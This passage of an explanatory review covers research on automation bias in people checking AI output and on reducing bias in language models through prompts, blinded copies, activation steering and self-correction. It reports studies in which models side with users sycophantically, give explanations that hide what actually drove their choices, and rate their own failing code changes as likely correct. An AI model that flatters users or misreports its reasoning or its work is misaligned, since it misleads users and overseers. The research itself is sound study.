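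Romeo and Conti describe studies on the effect of seeing an AI's advice before or after forming one's own view. In one, people who saw an AI's assessment of a defendant's guilt first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, with radiologists and cardiologists, seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy but made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who answered first sometimes clung to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and trusted the AI too much later when it agreed. People can also cling to their first answers when they judge before hearing one another, and the remedy is similar. The employer can send disagreements between the reviewer and the AI to a third person.

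If a reviewer has to write her own medical summary before seeing the AI's, the AI saves her no time. She could instead note the patient's allergies and drug doses from the record before opening the AI's summary. A 30-second wait is simpler, but over 1,000 summaries it adds up to more than eight hours. The time people have after seeing the AI's answer also matters. In a study of 40 people that Romeo and Conti describe, the answer influenced them more when they had less time to decide.

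### A traffic light for each answer

Forcing slows reviewers down on every output, including the many that are right. If they could see how reliable each answer was, they could spend their time on the doubtful ones. After finding in an earlier trial that trained physicians were vulnerable to wrong advice, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June.

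Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a rating of each recommendation. This rating was the average from three other language models of different families, shown as a number and a coloured light.

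According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with the standard warnings. The registration also required physicians to have had at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output.

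Graders scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the cues helped, but the benefit could be anything from slight to large.

The trial doesn't show whether the cues made physicians think better or just gave them more information. A red light meant that other models had rated the recommendation as doubtful, so a physician could have improved her score by distrusting everything red, without examining the case more closely. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have added a group that received prompts to recheck randomly chosen cases. They would also have needed separate groups for the accuracy reminder and the light, since the same physicians saw both. The 7.6 points combine results for sound and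 flawed advice, so physicians could have improved by more than that on the flawed cases while doing worse on the sound ones.

A physician who has learned to go by the colour of the lights has no protection when all the models make the same mistake, though a hospital might not care why the cues work as long as the lights are right. Shared mistakes were probably rare in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice and the other models had no reason to make the same ones. But ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from gaps in knowledge that other models also have.

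Showing reviewers the AI's own confidence has worked less well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Ratings from other models may help more because they add a second opinion, but they require three more ratings per case. A simple display can also discourage checking. In a hiring study that Romeo and Conti describe, people checked less when a dashboard reduced each candidate to a single matching score, though their decisions did not get worse.

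### Explaining the AI's reasoning

Explanations could help a reviewer see where the AI went wrong, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not improve decisions. Complicated explanations can overload people, and very simple ones can mislead them. In one study, 92 radiologists saw maps highlighting the areas of a mammogram that led to the AI's suggestion. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to cause over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas.

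Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations either. Their experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they provide little evidence about the fluent explanations that current language models write.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. People gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own. Some also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had set the AI to be wrong half the time. People who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, and this association was almost equally strong whether the AI was right or wrong. They also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following more wrong advice.

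Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase over-reliance, which goes further than their evidence. They randomly assigned the explanations but not how transparent people found the AI, and trusting people may rate everything about a system highly. The explanations themselves had a correlation of only 0.04 with switching to right answers and 0.11 with switching to wrong ones, and with 200 people, neither is distinguishable from zero.

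The best result in favour of explanations comes from a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw the language model GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning got 7.2 percentage points more cases right than those who saw a brief answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Part of this advantage may be due to the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained after adjusting for this difference. It disappeared in an analysis limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every version, though that analysis left out the cases where help mattered most.

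Radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time without it. These figures do not support Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The reasoning also increased the amount radiologists had to read from 63 words per case to about 189.

A third group saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. They followed a wrong top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. The model made more mistakes in this format, so the cases were not the same, but listing alternatives did not make these radiologists more critical. They may have assumed that the right answer had to be on the list.

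Explanations are more likely to reduce over-reliance on AI when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations did this only if checking took less effort than solving the problem. For example, following a marked route through a maze is easier than finding one. In a medical summary, a link from each dose to the line in the patient's record would let the reviewer check it in seconds, whereas a paragraph arguing that the dose is reasonable would leave her with just as much to look up.

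### Questions and counter-arguments

An interface can also prompt the reviewer to challenge the output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people doing writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both kinds, and a control group answered none.

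The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Asking both kinds of question was no improvement and may have done harm. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which again suggests that their preferences are a poor guide. The questions about assumptions may have worked better because they pointed people to something they could compare with the task they were given.

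Reading a ready-made counter-argument would take the reviewer less effort than finding her own. But if 950 of 1,000 outputs are right and every output comes with a counter-argument, 950 of the counter-arguments will be against correct answers. A language model could make many of these sound convincing. Counter-arguments are therefore safer when they name something the reviewer can look up, such as a test result that contradicts the diagnosis.

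### Planting known errors

Airport security systems sometimes insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, then notify the screener that the weapon was a test. An employer could do the same with AI output by planting a faulty summary and telling the reviewer about it after she accepts or rejects it. This would give her feedback that her job otherwise lacks and let her employer measure how many errors she catches.

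Planting errors in AI output also makes errors less rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. The team later found that most of this difference arose because people need more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. Planting errors may therefore help reviewers catch more real errors, but also lead them to reject more correct outputs.

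Frequent errors are not enough to keep people alert. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation with an AI's help. The AI was wrong on one in every five biographies. People who did them all in one session accepted about 47% of the wrong answers at the start and 60% by the end, according to the fitted trend, while their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly help. The study was small, and it used the wrong answers to measure over-reliance, not to give feedback.

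Feedback doesn't always keep people careful. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 160 students managing simulated unmanned vehicles, in which feedback meant to correct their trust did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

Adding 50 summaries with planted errors to 1,000 real ones increases the workload by 5%. If the reviewer catches 20 of the planted errors, her catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to spot only the planted ones. Someone also has to make sure that none of them reaches a patient's file. The employer should also include summaries known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

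### What a higher catch rate costs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 summaries, of which 50 are wrong. A new procedure raises the share of errors a reviewer catches from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of correct summaries she rejects from 2% to 6%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 20 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 20 |
| Right summaries rejected | 19 | 57 |
| Correct decisions | 951 | 923 |

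The procedure cuts missed errors by a third but leads to 28 fewer correct decisions. Her sensitivity, d′, stays at about 1.8, so she is no better at telling right summaries from wrong ones. Her threshold, c, falls from about 1.15 to 0.65, so she rejects more summaries. Her employer could have had the same result by asking her to reject more, without paying for a new procedure.

Leaving aside the extra time, the trade is worth making if

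harm of a missed error / harm of a needless rejection > (0.04 × 950) / (0.20 × 50) = 3.8

Whether the additional rejections are worthwhile depends on what happens to a rejected summary. If a colleague spends ten minutes on each one, the 48 additional rejections take eight hours, or 48 minutes for each additional error caught. That is worth the time for dangerous doses but not for misspelt street names. If a rejection delays urgent treatment, a needless one can do as much harm as a missed error, so the additional rejections are not worthwhile.

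Whether the changes are worthwhile also depends on how common errors are. If only 5 of the 1,000 summaries were wrong, the same changes would catch one more error and reject 40 more correct summaries, so missing an error would have to be 40 times as harmful as rejecting a correct summary to justify them. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, and the gains and losses from forcing roughly cancelled out. If the AI had been wrong one time in 20 and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by about four percentage points.

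### When the reviewer cannot judge the output unaided

A reviewer can also lack the knowledge to do better, however carefully she works. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of them:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
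| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who knew more about birds than the AI apparently also knew when to overrule it. People judging the hotel reviews were only slightly better than a coin toss, and their corrections made the AI's answers worse. The same pattern appeared across the 106 experiments. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together beat either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, though still better than people alone.

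Answering first is little use to someone in this position. Suppose she is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

With the figures for hotel reviews, this is 69%. She would do best to accept the AI's answer even when she disagrees with it, so answering first has only wasted her time. A traffic light might still help her, but she would be relying on the other models' judgment instead of her own.

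A reviewer who cannot tell whether the diagnosis in an AI summary is right can still compare the patient's age, allergies and doses with the record. Her employer could assign her those checks and send the diagnosis to a doctor, instead of asking her to approve the whole summary.

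## Telling a language model about its biases

A reviewer has less to catch if the model makes fewer errors. The easiest thing a developer can try is adding a line to the prompt that warns the model about a bias or tells it to ignore something. Similar warnings did little for people who had seen an anchor or learned an answer, but researchers can measure a warning's effect much more precisely in a model.

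### Comparing a model with itself

Someone who has read that a job applicant is a woman can't judge the application as if they didn't know. Researchers therefore compare groups of people, which shows whether a detail sways people on average but not whether it swayed a particular decision. Researchers can give a language model the same case twice, once with the detail and once without, because the second run starts with no memory of the first. The difference between the answers is the effect of the detail on that decision.

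In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used this method on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba. They adapted 65 scenarios from an older dataset by Alex Tamkin and colleagues. Each scenario asks for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and "yes" is always the better outcome for that person. Eight versions of each scenario covered the combinations of four races and two genders, and a ninth, blinded version left out race and gender and used "they".

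The comparison works only if the versions are otherwise identical. In the original dataset, a language model had written each version separately and described 60-year-old military recruits as "elderly", "older" or "young" depending on their race and gender. Of 1,890 sets of prompts that should have differed only in race, 91% differed in other ways too. Christian and Mazor fixed this by generating every version from a single template.

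A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they could measure how strongly it leaned towards "yes" as well as which answer it gave. They expressed this in *logits*:

lean towards yes = ln [P(yes) / P(no)]

At zero logits, the two answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. A shift of 3.85 logits raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 98%. If the probability starts at 99.3%, the same shift raises it only to 99.99%, so even a large shift in logits may hardly ever change the answer.

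### Instructions to ignore race and gender

The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from their own blinded answers.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 logits | 1.34 logits |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without race and gender | 7.25 | 3.81 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing race and gender | 9.24 | 5.46 |

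By this measure, every instruction made the model's answers worse, and the one that asked directly for the blinded answer had the worst result. For the rewritten version, the researchers inserted a correct redaction into the conversation as if the model had written it, but the model still didn't give the blinded answer.

Yet the same instructions reduced the differences between groups. Both models still favoured Black people under the three direct instructions, and Qwen still favoured women under two of them. With the rewritten version, neither race nor gender made a detectable difference.

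Both results can be true at once. Suppose a model's blinded answer is 1 logit towards "yes". With gender included, it gives men 2 and women 1. After an instruction, it gives both 4. The gap between men and women has fallen from 1 to 0, but the average distance from the blinded answer has grown from 0.5 to 3. The instruction has helped if the applicants are competing for one job, but a bank that lends to everyone who meets a standard may now approve loans that the blinded model would have refused.

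Averages also obscure cases in which an instruction reverses the direction of a bias. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender.

The growing distances don't prove that the instructions made the models more sensitive to race and gender. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer, and none of the conditions added an unrelated sentence as a control. Asking what the model would have decided also made "yes" much more likely, especially where the blinded answer was "no", so the question's wording may explain part of the increase in distance. The experiment does show that asking a model for its blinded answer is a poor way to get it.

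### Siding with the user

Christian and Mazor also tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user regardless of merit. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about when to wash up, with an account from each side. The model always received both accounts in full, but they varied which account was labelled "mine" and which "theirs", as well as which came first.

Labelling a side as the user's moved GPT-4.1 towards it by an average of 9.34 logits, and Qwen by 16.10. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 logits under every instruction, while GPT-4.1's shrank to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most of them. But when the prompt said "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor", GPT-4.1 sided against the user by 5.94 logits. That instruction had moved its answers by about 15 logits, when about 9 would have removed the bias. People who know the direction of a bias but not its size can overcorrect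 in the same way.

A user who asks for an honest opinion with this instruction may therefore get an unfairly harsh one, and she can't tell from the answer whether it is. Even without any instruction, GPT-4.1 favoured the user in most disputes and the other side in some, and these errors don't cancel out for the people involved.

### Consulting a copy that never saw the detail

Christian and Mazor also gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself and reading the reply. They intended the model to remove the race and gender from a scenario, ask the copy to decide, and then give its own answer.

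The models didn't use the tool very reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its messages to the copy, but when it was told to ignore race and gender, a third of its messages still contained gendered words like "he" or "her". In the disputes, Qwen hardly used the tool at all, and GPT-4.1 often left out information that the copy needed.

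The researchers themselves therefore supplied the models with replies from a correctly blinded copy. In the race and gender scenarios, both models overwhelmingly followed the copy. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. In the disputes, where the copy saw the parties only as "Person D" and "Person Q", GPT-4.1 followed it 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. Both still favoured the user, but much less than under instructions alone.

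GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy's answer favored the user and 76% when it did not. Qwen showed the same tendency, although its reported rates of 94% and 89% don't fit its overall rate of 85%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes *knowingly* sycophantic, since they had an unbiased answer and overrode it. A simpler explanation is that the user's label was still in the conversation and influenced the final answer, which would produce the same pattern without any intention.

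A developer can avoid the problem by using the copy's answer as the final one. If race has no place in a loan decision, ordinary software can remove it, with no need to involve a model that has seen it. Consulting a copy makes more sense when a detail comes up in a conversation that has to continue, for example when a doctor asks a model to check a medical summary and mentions that she thinks it is fine. This takes at least one extra run of the model and leaves a record of what the copy was given and whether the model overrode the copy's answer.

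### What the warnings in CogBias said

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested added instructions against a wider range of biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They conclude that prompting greatly reduces some biases and makes others worse. The instructions, given in their appendix, were worded differently for each kind of bias.

| Bias | What the added text said | Effect |
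|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first option in opinion questions | The options are in random order | Independence from position up 40.5 points |
| Stereotyping | Use only the given facts, avoid stereotypes, say "Unknown" if unsure | Accuracy up 5.9 points |
| Favouring one of two texts because of its position | The order is irrelevant, so do not let it influence you | Accuracy down 1.1 points, independence from position down 0.9 |
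| Errors of judgment, such as framing effects | Think carefully and use only objective facts | Accuracy down 4.4 points |

The large improvement in the first row is not good evidence that warnings work, because the researchers also reshuffled the options. Suppose a model always picks the answer that living standards will "get better", wherever that option appears. If the option is always listed first, the model seems to have an extreme preference for first options. Reshuffling makes this apparent preference disappear, even though the warning had no effect.

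The third row is a fairer test because the warning named the bias and told the models not to show it, but this did not reduce the bias. Before any warning, the order of the two texts determined the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen.

The text about stereotypes helped, and it also told the models what to answer when the facts were insufficient. The text about judgment didn't help, and it gave no such instruction and named no bias or better method. Its failure shows that telling a model to think carefully may not help, but it doesn't show that a warning backfires.

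Results varied widely between individual errors of judgment. Accuracy rose from 18% to 24% on framing effects but fell from 43% to 22% on *hyperbolic discounting*, an excessive preference for rewards that come soon. Accuracy here means giving the same answer as without the biasing detail, so an instruction can lower it just by changing the model's answers, as may have happened with race and gender.

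### Subtracting a bias from a model's activations

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove biases without relying on instructions. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these for pairs of prompts, one of which encouraged a bias while the other discouraged it, and took the average difference as the "direction" of the bias. They then subtracted a multiple of that direction while the model was working:

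new activations = activations − α × direction

where α sets the strength. This is called *activation steering*. It requires access to the inside of the model, so they could do it only with Llama and Qwen.

It took steering strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 to reduce the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. According to the paper's summary, this barely reduced Llama's ability on other tasks, but according to the appendix, Llama kept its ability at a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. In an early test with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. Steering Qwen against errors of judgment lowered its average score on 25 other tests by 19 points and its score on one set of medical questions by 50 points.

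The learned directions may also have had little to do with bias. Disturbing a model enough to change its answers will change some biased answers too, and when the researchers subtracted random directions instead, bias fell by about as much. None of the eight comparisons between learned and random directions showed a significant difference, and the random ones reduced bias slightly more in three.

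*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports a more careful use of the method. For each model, the researchers chose the strength that corrected as many biased answers as possible while preserving at least 90% of the answers that were already right. They call the improvement modest. Under that limit, a model that starts with 900 of 1,000 answers right could lose up to 90 of them, and the method would then have to correct 90 of the other 100 to break even.

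### More detailed prompts

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study in this area. It covers 45 models, from open models small enough for a phone to GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered questions based on 220 scenarios about eight biases, with prompts at five levels of detail. The lowest level gave little more than the question. Higher levels added context, restated the task clearly, divided it into steps and asked for an objective or accurate answer. The highest also supplied true background information. The table shows the share of biased answers, averaged over the models.

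| Bias | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight biases | 39% | 37% | 36% | 35% | 35% |
| Judging risk by a vivid example | 28% | 18% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Framing | 53% | 49% | 44% | 46% | 45% |
| Blaming character and overlooking the situation | 33% | 42% | 48% | 45% | 46% |

More detail in the prompt reduced bias a little on average, and a lot when the bias came from a vivid example, such as a friend's story about a frightening flight. But it made models more likely to blame someone's behaviour on their character. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra context drew attention to the misleading part of the scenario.

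None of these prompts named the bias, so the study is evidence that explaining a task well helps, but not that warnings do. The scoring was also generous, because an answer that missed the question counted as unbiased. And some "biased" answers may be sensible. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are together, one in overalls and the other in smart clothes, and a model that takes the smartly dressed one for the therapist counts as biased. But clothes are evidence about someone's job, and a person who guessed the same way would usually be right.

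The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. The share of biased answers ranged from 18% for o4-mini to 57% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5. Models trained to reason before answering did better on framing, but not consistently on other biases.

### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these three studies with far more capable ones. Fewer tests cover models from late 2025 and 2026, but they also show that an instruction's wording matters a great deal.

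In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer-science papers. They kept the titles and abstracts the same but swapped signs of prestige, such as the journal or conference, citation counts and authors' institutions, between high-ranking and low-ranking papers. The models changed their recommendation in 39% of cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but the changes tended to favour papers that had gained the signs of prestige.

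A mild instruction to judge only technical contribution and disregard fame, institutions and citations increased the bias in the three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A stronger instruction to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only by the abstract reduced changes across the eight models by 13 percentage points, to 31%. The mild version apparently left out the journal or conference, which had the most influence in a pilot study with smaller models, so the strong version may have worked better because it covered every sign of prestige and specified what to use instead.

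The instructions reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations more than they reduced its influence. Someone who checked only the explanations would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

The best result for prompting comes from *Augur* (2026), a paper on simulating how people react to changes in products and policies. Models had to sort 50 cases into categories, and they chose "mitigate" far too often. Adding a passage to the prompt that defined the categories and warned against hedging raised accuracy from 46% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 44% to 68% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 38% to 66% for GPT-5.2. "Mitigate" was the correct answer in only 10 cases, and Sonnet chose it 36 times before the change and 16 times after. The definitions probably account for much of the improvement, because the models had previously had to guess what the categories meant.

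Other findings are less encouraging. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models marked students down for their writing style despite an explicit instruction not to. The paper calls this a failure of prompting, but it has no results for the same prompt without the instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction helped. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how a prompt was framed changed the size of a bias towards benevolent answers but didn't remove it.

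*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such mixed results. The researchers gave four models 4,442 questions of opinion and looked for answers that a model gave repeatedly even though others were just as plausible. Only about a quarter of these preferences persisted when the researchers put the question in a different scenario. These were harder to remove, whether by prompting or further training. Before trying to correct a bias, a developer can therefore reword the question to see whether the bias comes from the model or only from the prompt.

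### How far the comparison with people holds

Models and people fail in similar ways. Fischhoff's volunteers could not work out how they would have answered without seeing the solution, and GPT-4.1 had the same problem with decisions it would have made without being told someone's race. The students who denied that an ID number had affected their estimates resemble the models whose explanations stopped mentioning prestige while their choices still depended on it.

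Bias may have quite different causes in people and in models. Fischhoff thought that people absorb a new fact into the rest of their knowledge and cannot separate it again. A model's prompt still contains the fact, word for word, while the model produces its answer. An instruction to ignore race also adds another mention of race to the prompt. Models have probably picked up some biases from human writing, while sycophancy seems to come largely from training on what users like. A remedy that works on people may therefore fail on models, and vice versa.

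The tests also differed in how much thinking they allowed. Fischhoff's volunteers could take their time over a question, but Christian and Mazor's models had to reply with a single word. A model that reasons at length before answering might follow an instruction better, or it might find better arguments for the biased answer.

The clearest practical difference between a model and a person is that a developer can give the same task to a fresh copy of the model with the misleading detail removed. This works only if someone has identified the detail and can remove every trace of it. A copy that doesn't see an applicant's race may still see the name of her school or a club she belongs to, which can indicate her race. Some biases also don't depend on the prompt, so if a model is overconfident because of how its developer trained it, a fresh copy will be just as overconfident.

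## Having a model check its own work

A developer can also ask a model to check its own answer without knowing what might have misled the model. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside help, such as test results, a search engine or a person's comments.

### Why a second look made answers worse in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tried this on the models of the time. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using that review. It then reviewed and revised its answer a second time. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

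| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

GPT-3.5 probably did so badly on the common-sense questions because they were multiple-choice and the wrong options looked relevant. Asking the model to look for problems may have pushed it towards another option.

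Earlier studies had found that reviewing helped, but some of them had used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. When reviewing was stopped this way, GPT-4's score in mathematics rose to 97.5%.

Without it, a review can do harm as well as good. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, b the share of right answers that the review spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

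accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

and the review helps only if

f / b > a / (1 − a)

For self-checking to improve a model that is right 50% of the time, the model must fix a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the share it fixes must be more than 19 times the share it spoils. A general instruction to doubt itself is therefore riskier for a more accurate model, which has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

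A review also takes extra computation, which a developer could spend on independent attempts. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated the mathematics questions, they got 83.0% right using nine responses per question. Taking the most common of nine independent answers was right on 88.2%.

### When checking is easier than solving

Newer models do better, especially when checking an answer is easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included problems in which a model must choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that a long logical formula comes out true. Finding a solution can take a lot of searching, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. On these problems, reviewing removed an average of about 66% of errors across five models.

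The results for one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, show how much the type of task matters. Figures are percentages of the questions in each set.

| Questions | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

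On the expert questions, the model changed more than three quarters of its right answers. Its score still rose slightly, though not significantly, because few of its original answers were right.

Across all five models together, reviewing their own work improved scores on every type of task. But Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing with several independent attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from having another try. In a word game, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and did worse as a result, so it can't have been judging which clues were worth keeping.

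Many current models reason at length before they answer and check their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of these checks confirmed the first answer, and that usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also checked their work more on easy problems than on hard ones.

### The same mistake in someone else's message

A model may miss its own mistake because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the mistake. In the other, it appeared at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. Some mistakes were as simple as "1 + 1 = 3", while others were errors that language models had made on difficult mathematics problems. Tsui defines the *self-correction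 blind spot* as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer / share corrected in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when a mistake is in its own answer instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 60% of the mistakes in the user's message but only 21% of the same mistakes in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct mistakes they had otherwise left in place.

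Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Most of the example answers used to train ordinary models contain no words like "wait" or "however", perhaps because people prefer polished answers. A typical example contained 30 such words in one large collection of reasoning examples and 170 in another. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of the collections reduced a small model's blind spot by 76%.

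The name recalls the human bias blind spot, but the cause may be more mundane. A model has to reply when a user's message contains a mistake, but it may stop after writing "The answer is 3" itself. Adding "Wait" after that answer makes it continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

Tsui also found a direction in two small models' activations that distinguished the user's text from the model's own. Subtracting it made the models correct more of their own mistakes, while subtracting random directions mostly had no effect. The bias directions in *CogBias* had done no better than random ones. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activations along Tsui's direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

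The 64.5% applies to mistakes that Tsui planted. When Tsui collected mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so attributing a mistake to someone else was usually not enough for a model to catch it. Tsui calls this range a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the models knew enough to catch. The figures also cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how many right answers "Wait" might make a model abandon.

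Models can also be too lenient when they judge their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten leading models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own, especially if they had just produced it. A developer who wants a model to approve or reject its own work should therefore at least use a new conversation for the review.

A good explanation of a mistake isn't evidence that a model could have caught it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models tried to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. After learning the correct matches, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. Yet without hints, it had made only 23% of the matches correctly, with an average confidence of 88%, the lowest accuracy and highest confidence of the six. The study used only three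 texts, which ran against stereotypes by design, so it can't show how common such errors are.

### Asking coding agents to find bugs

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks to complete as agents, working in many steps and using tools. Another copy of the same model then inspected each finished code change and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the changes worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

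The researchers also told copies of the model to look for bugs before giving an estimate, much as people can look for reasons against their own answers. One patch, which turned out to fail, was supposed to make a missing field appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the field through the program, found that later code would still leave it out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

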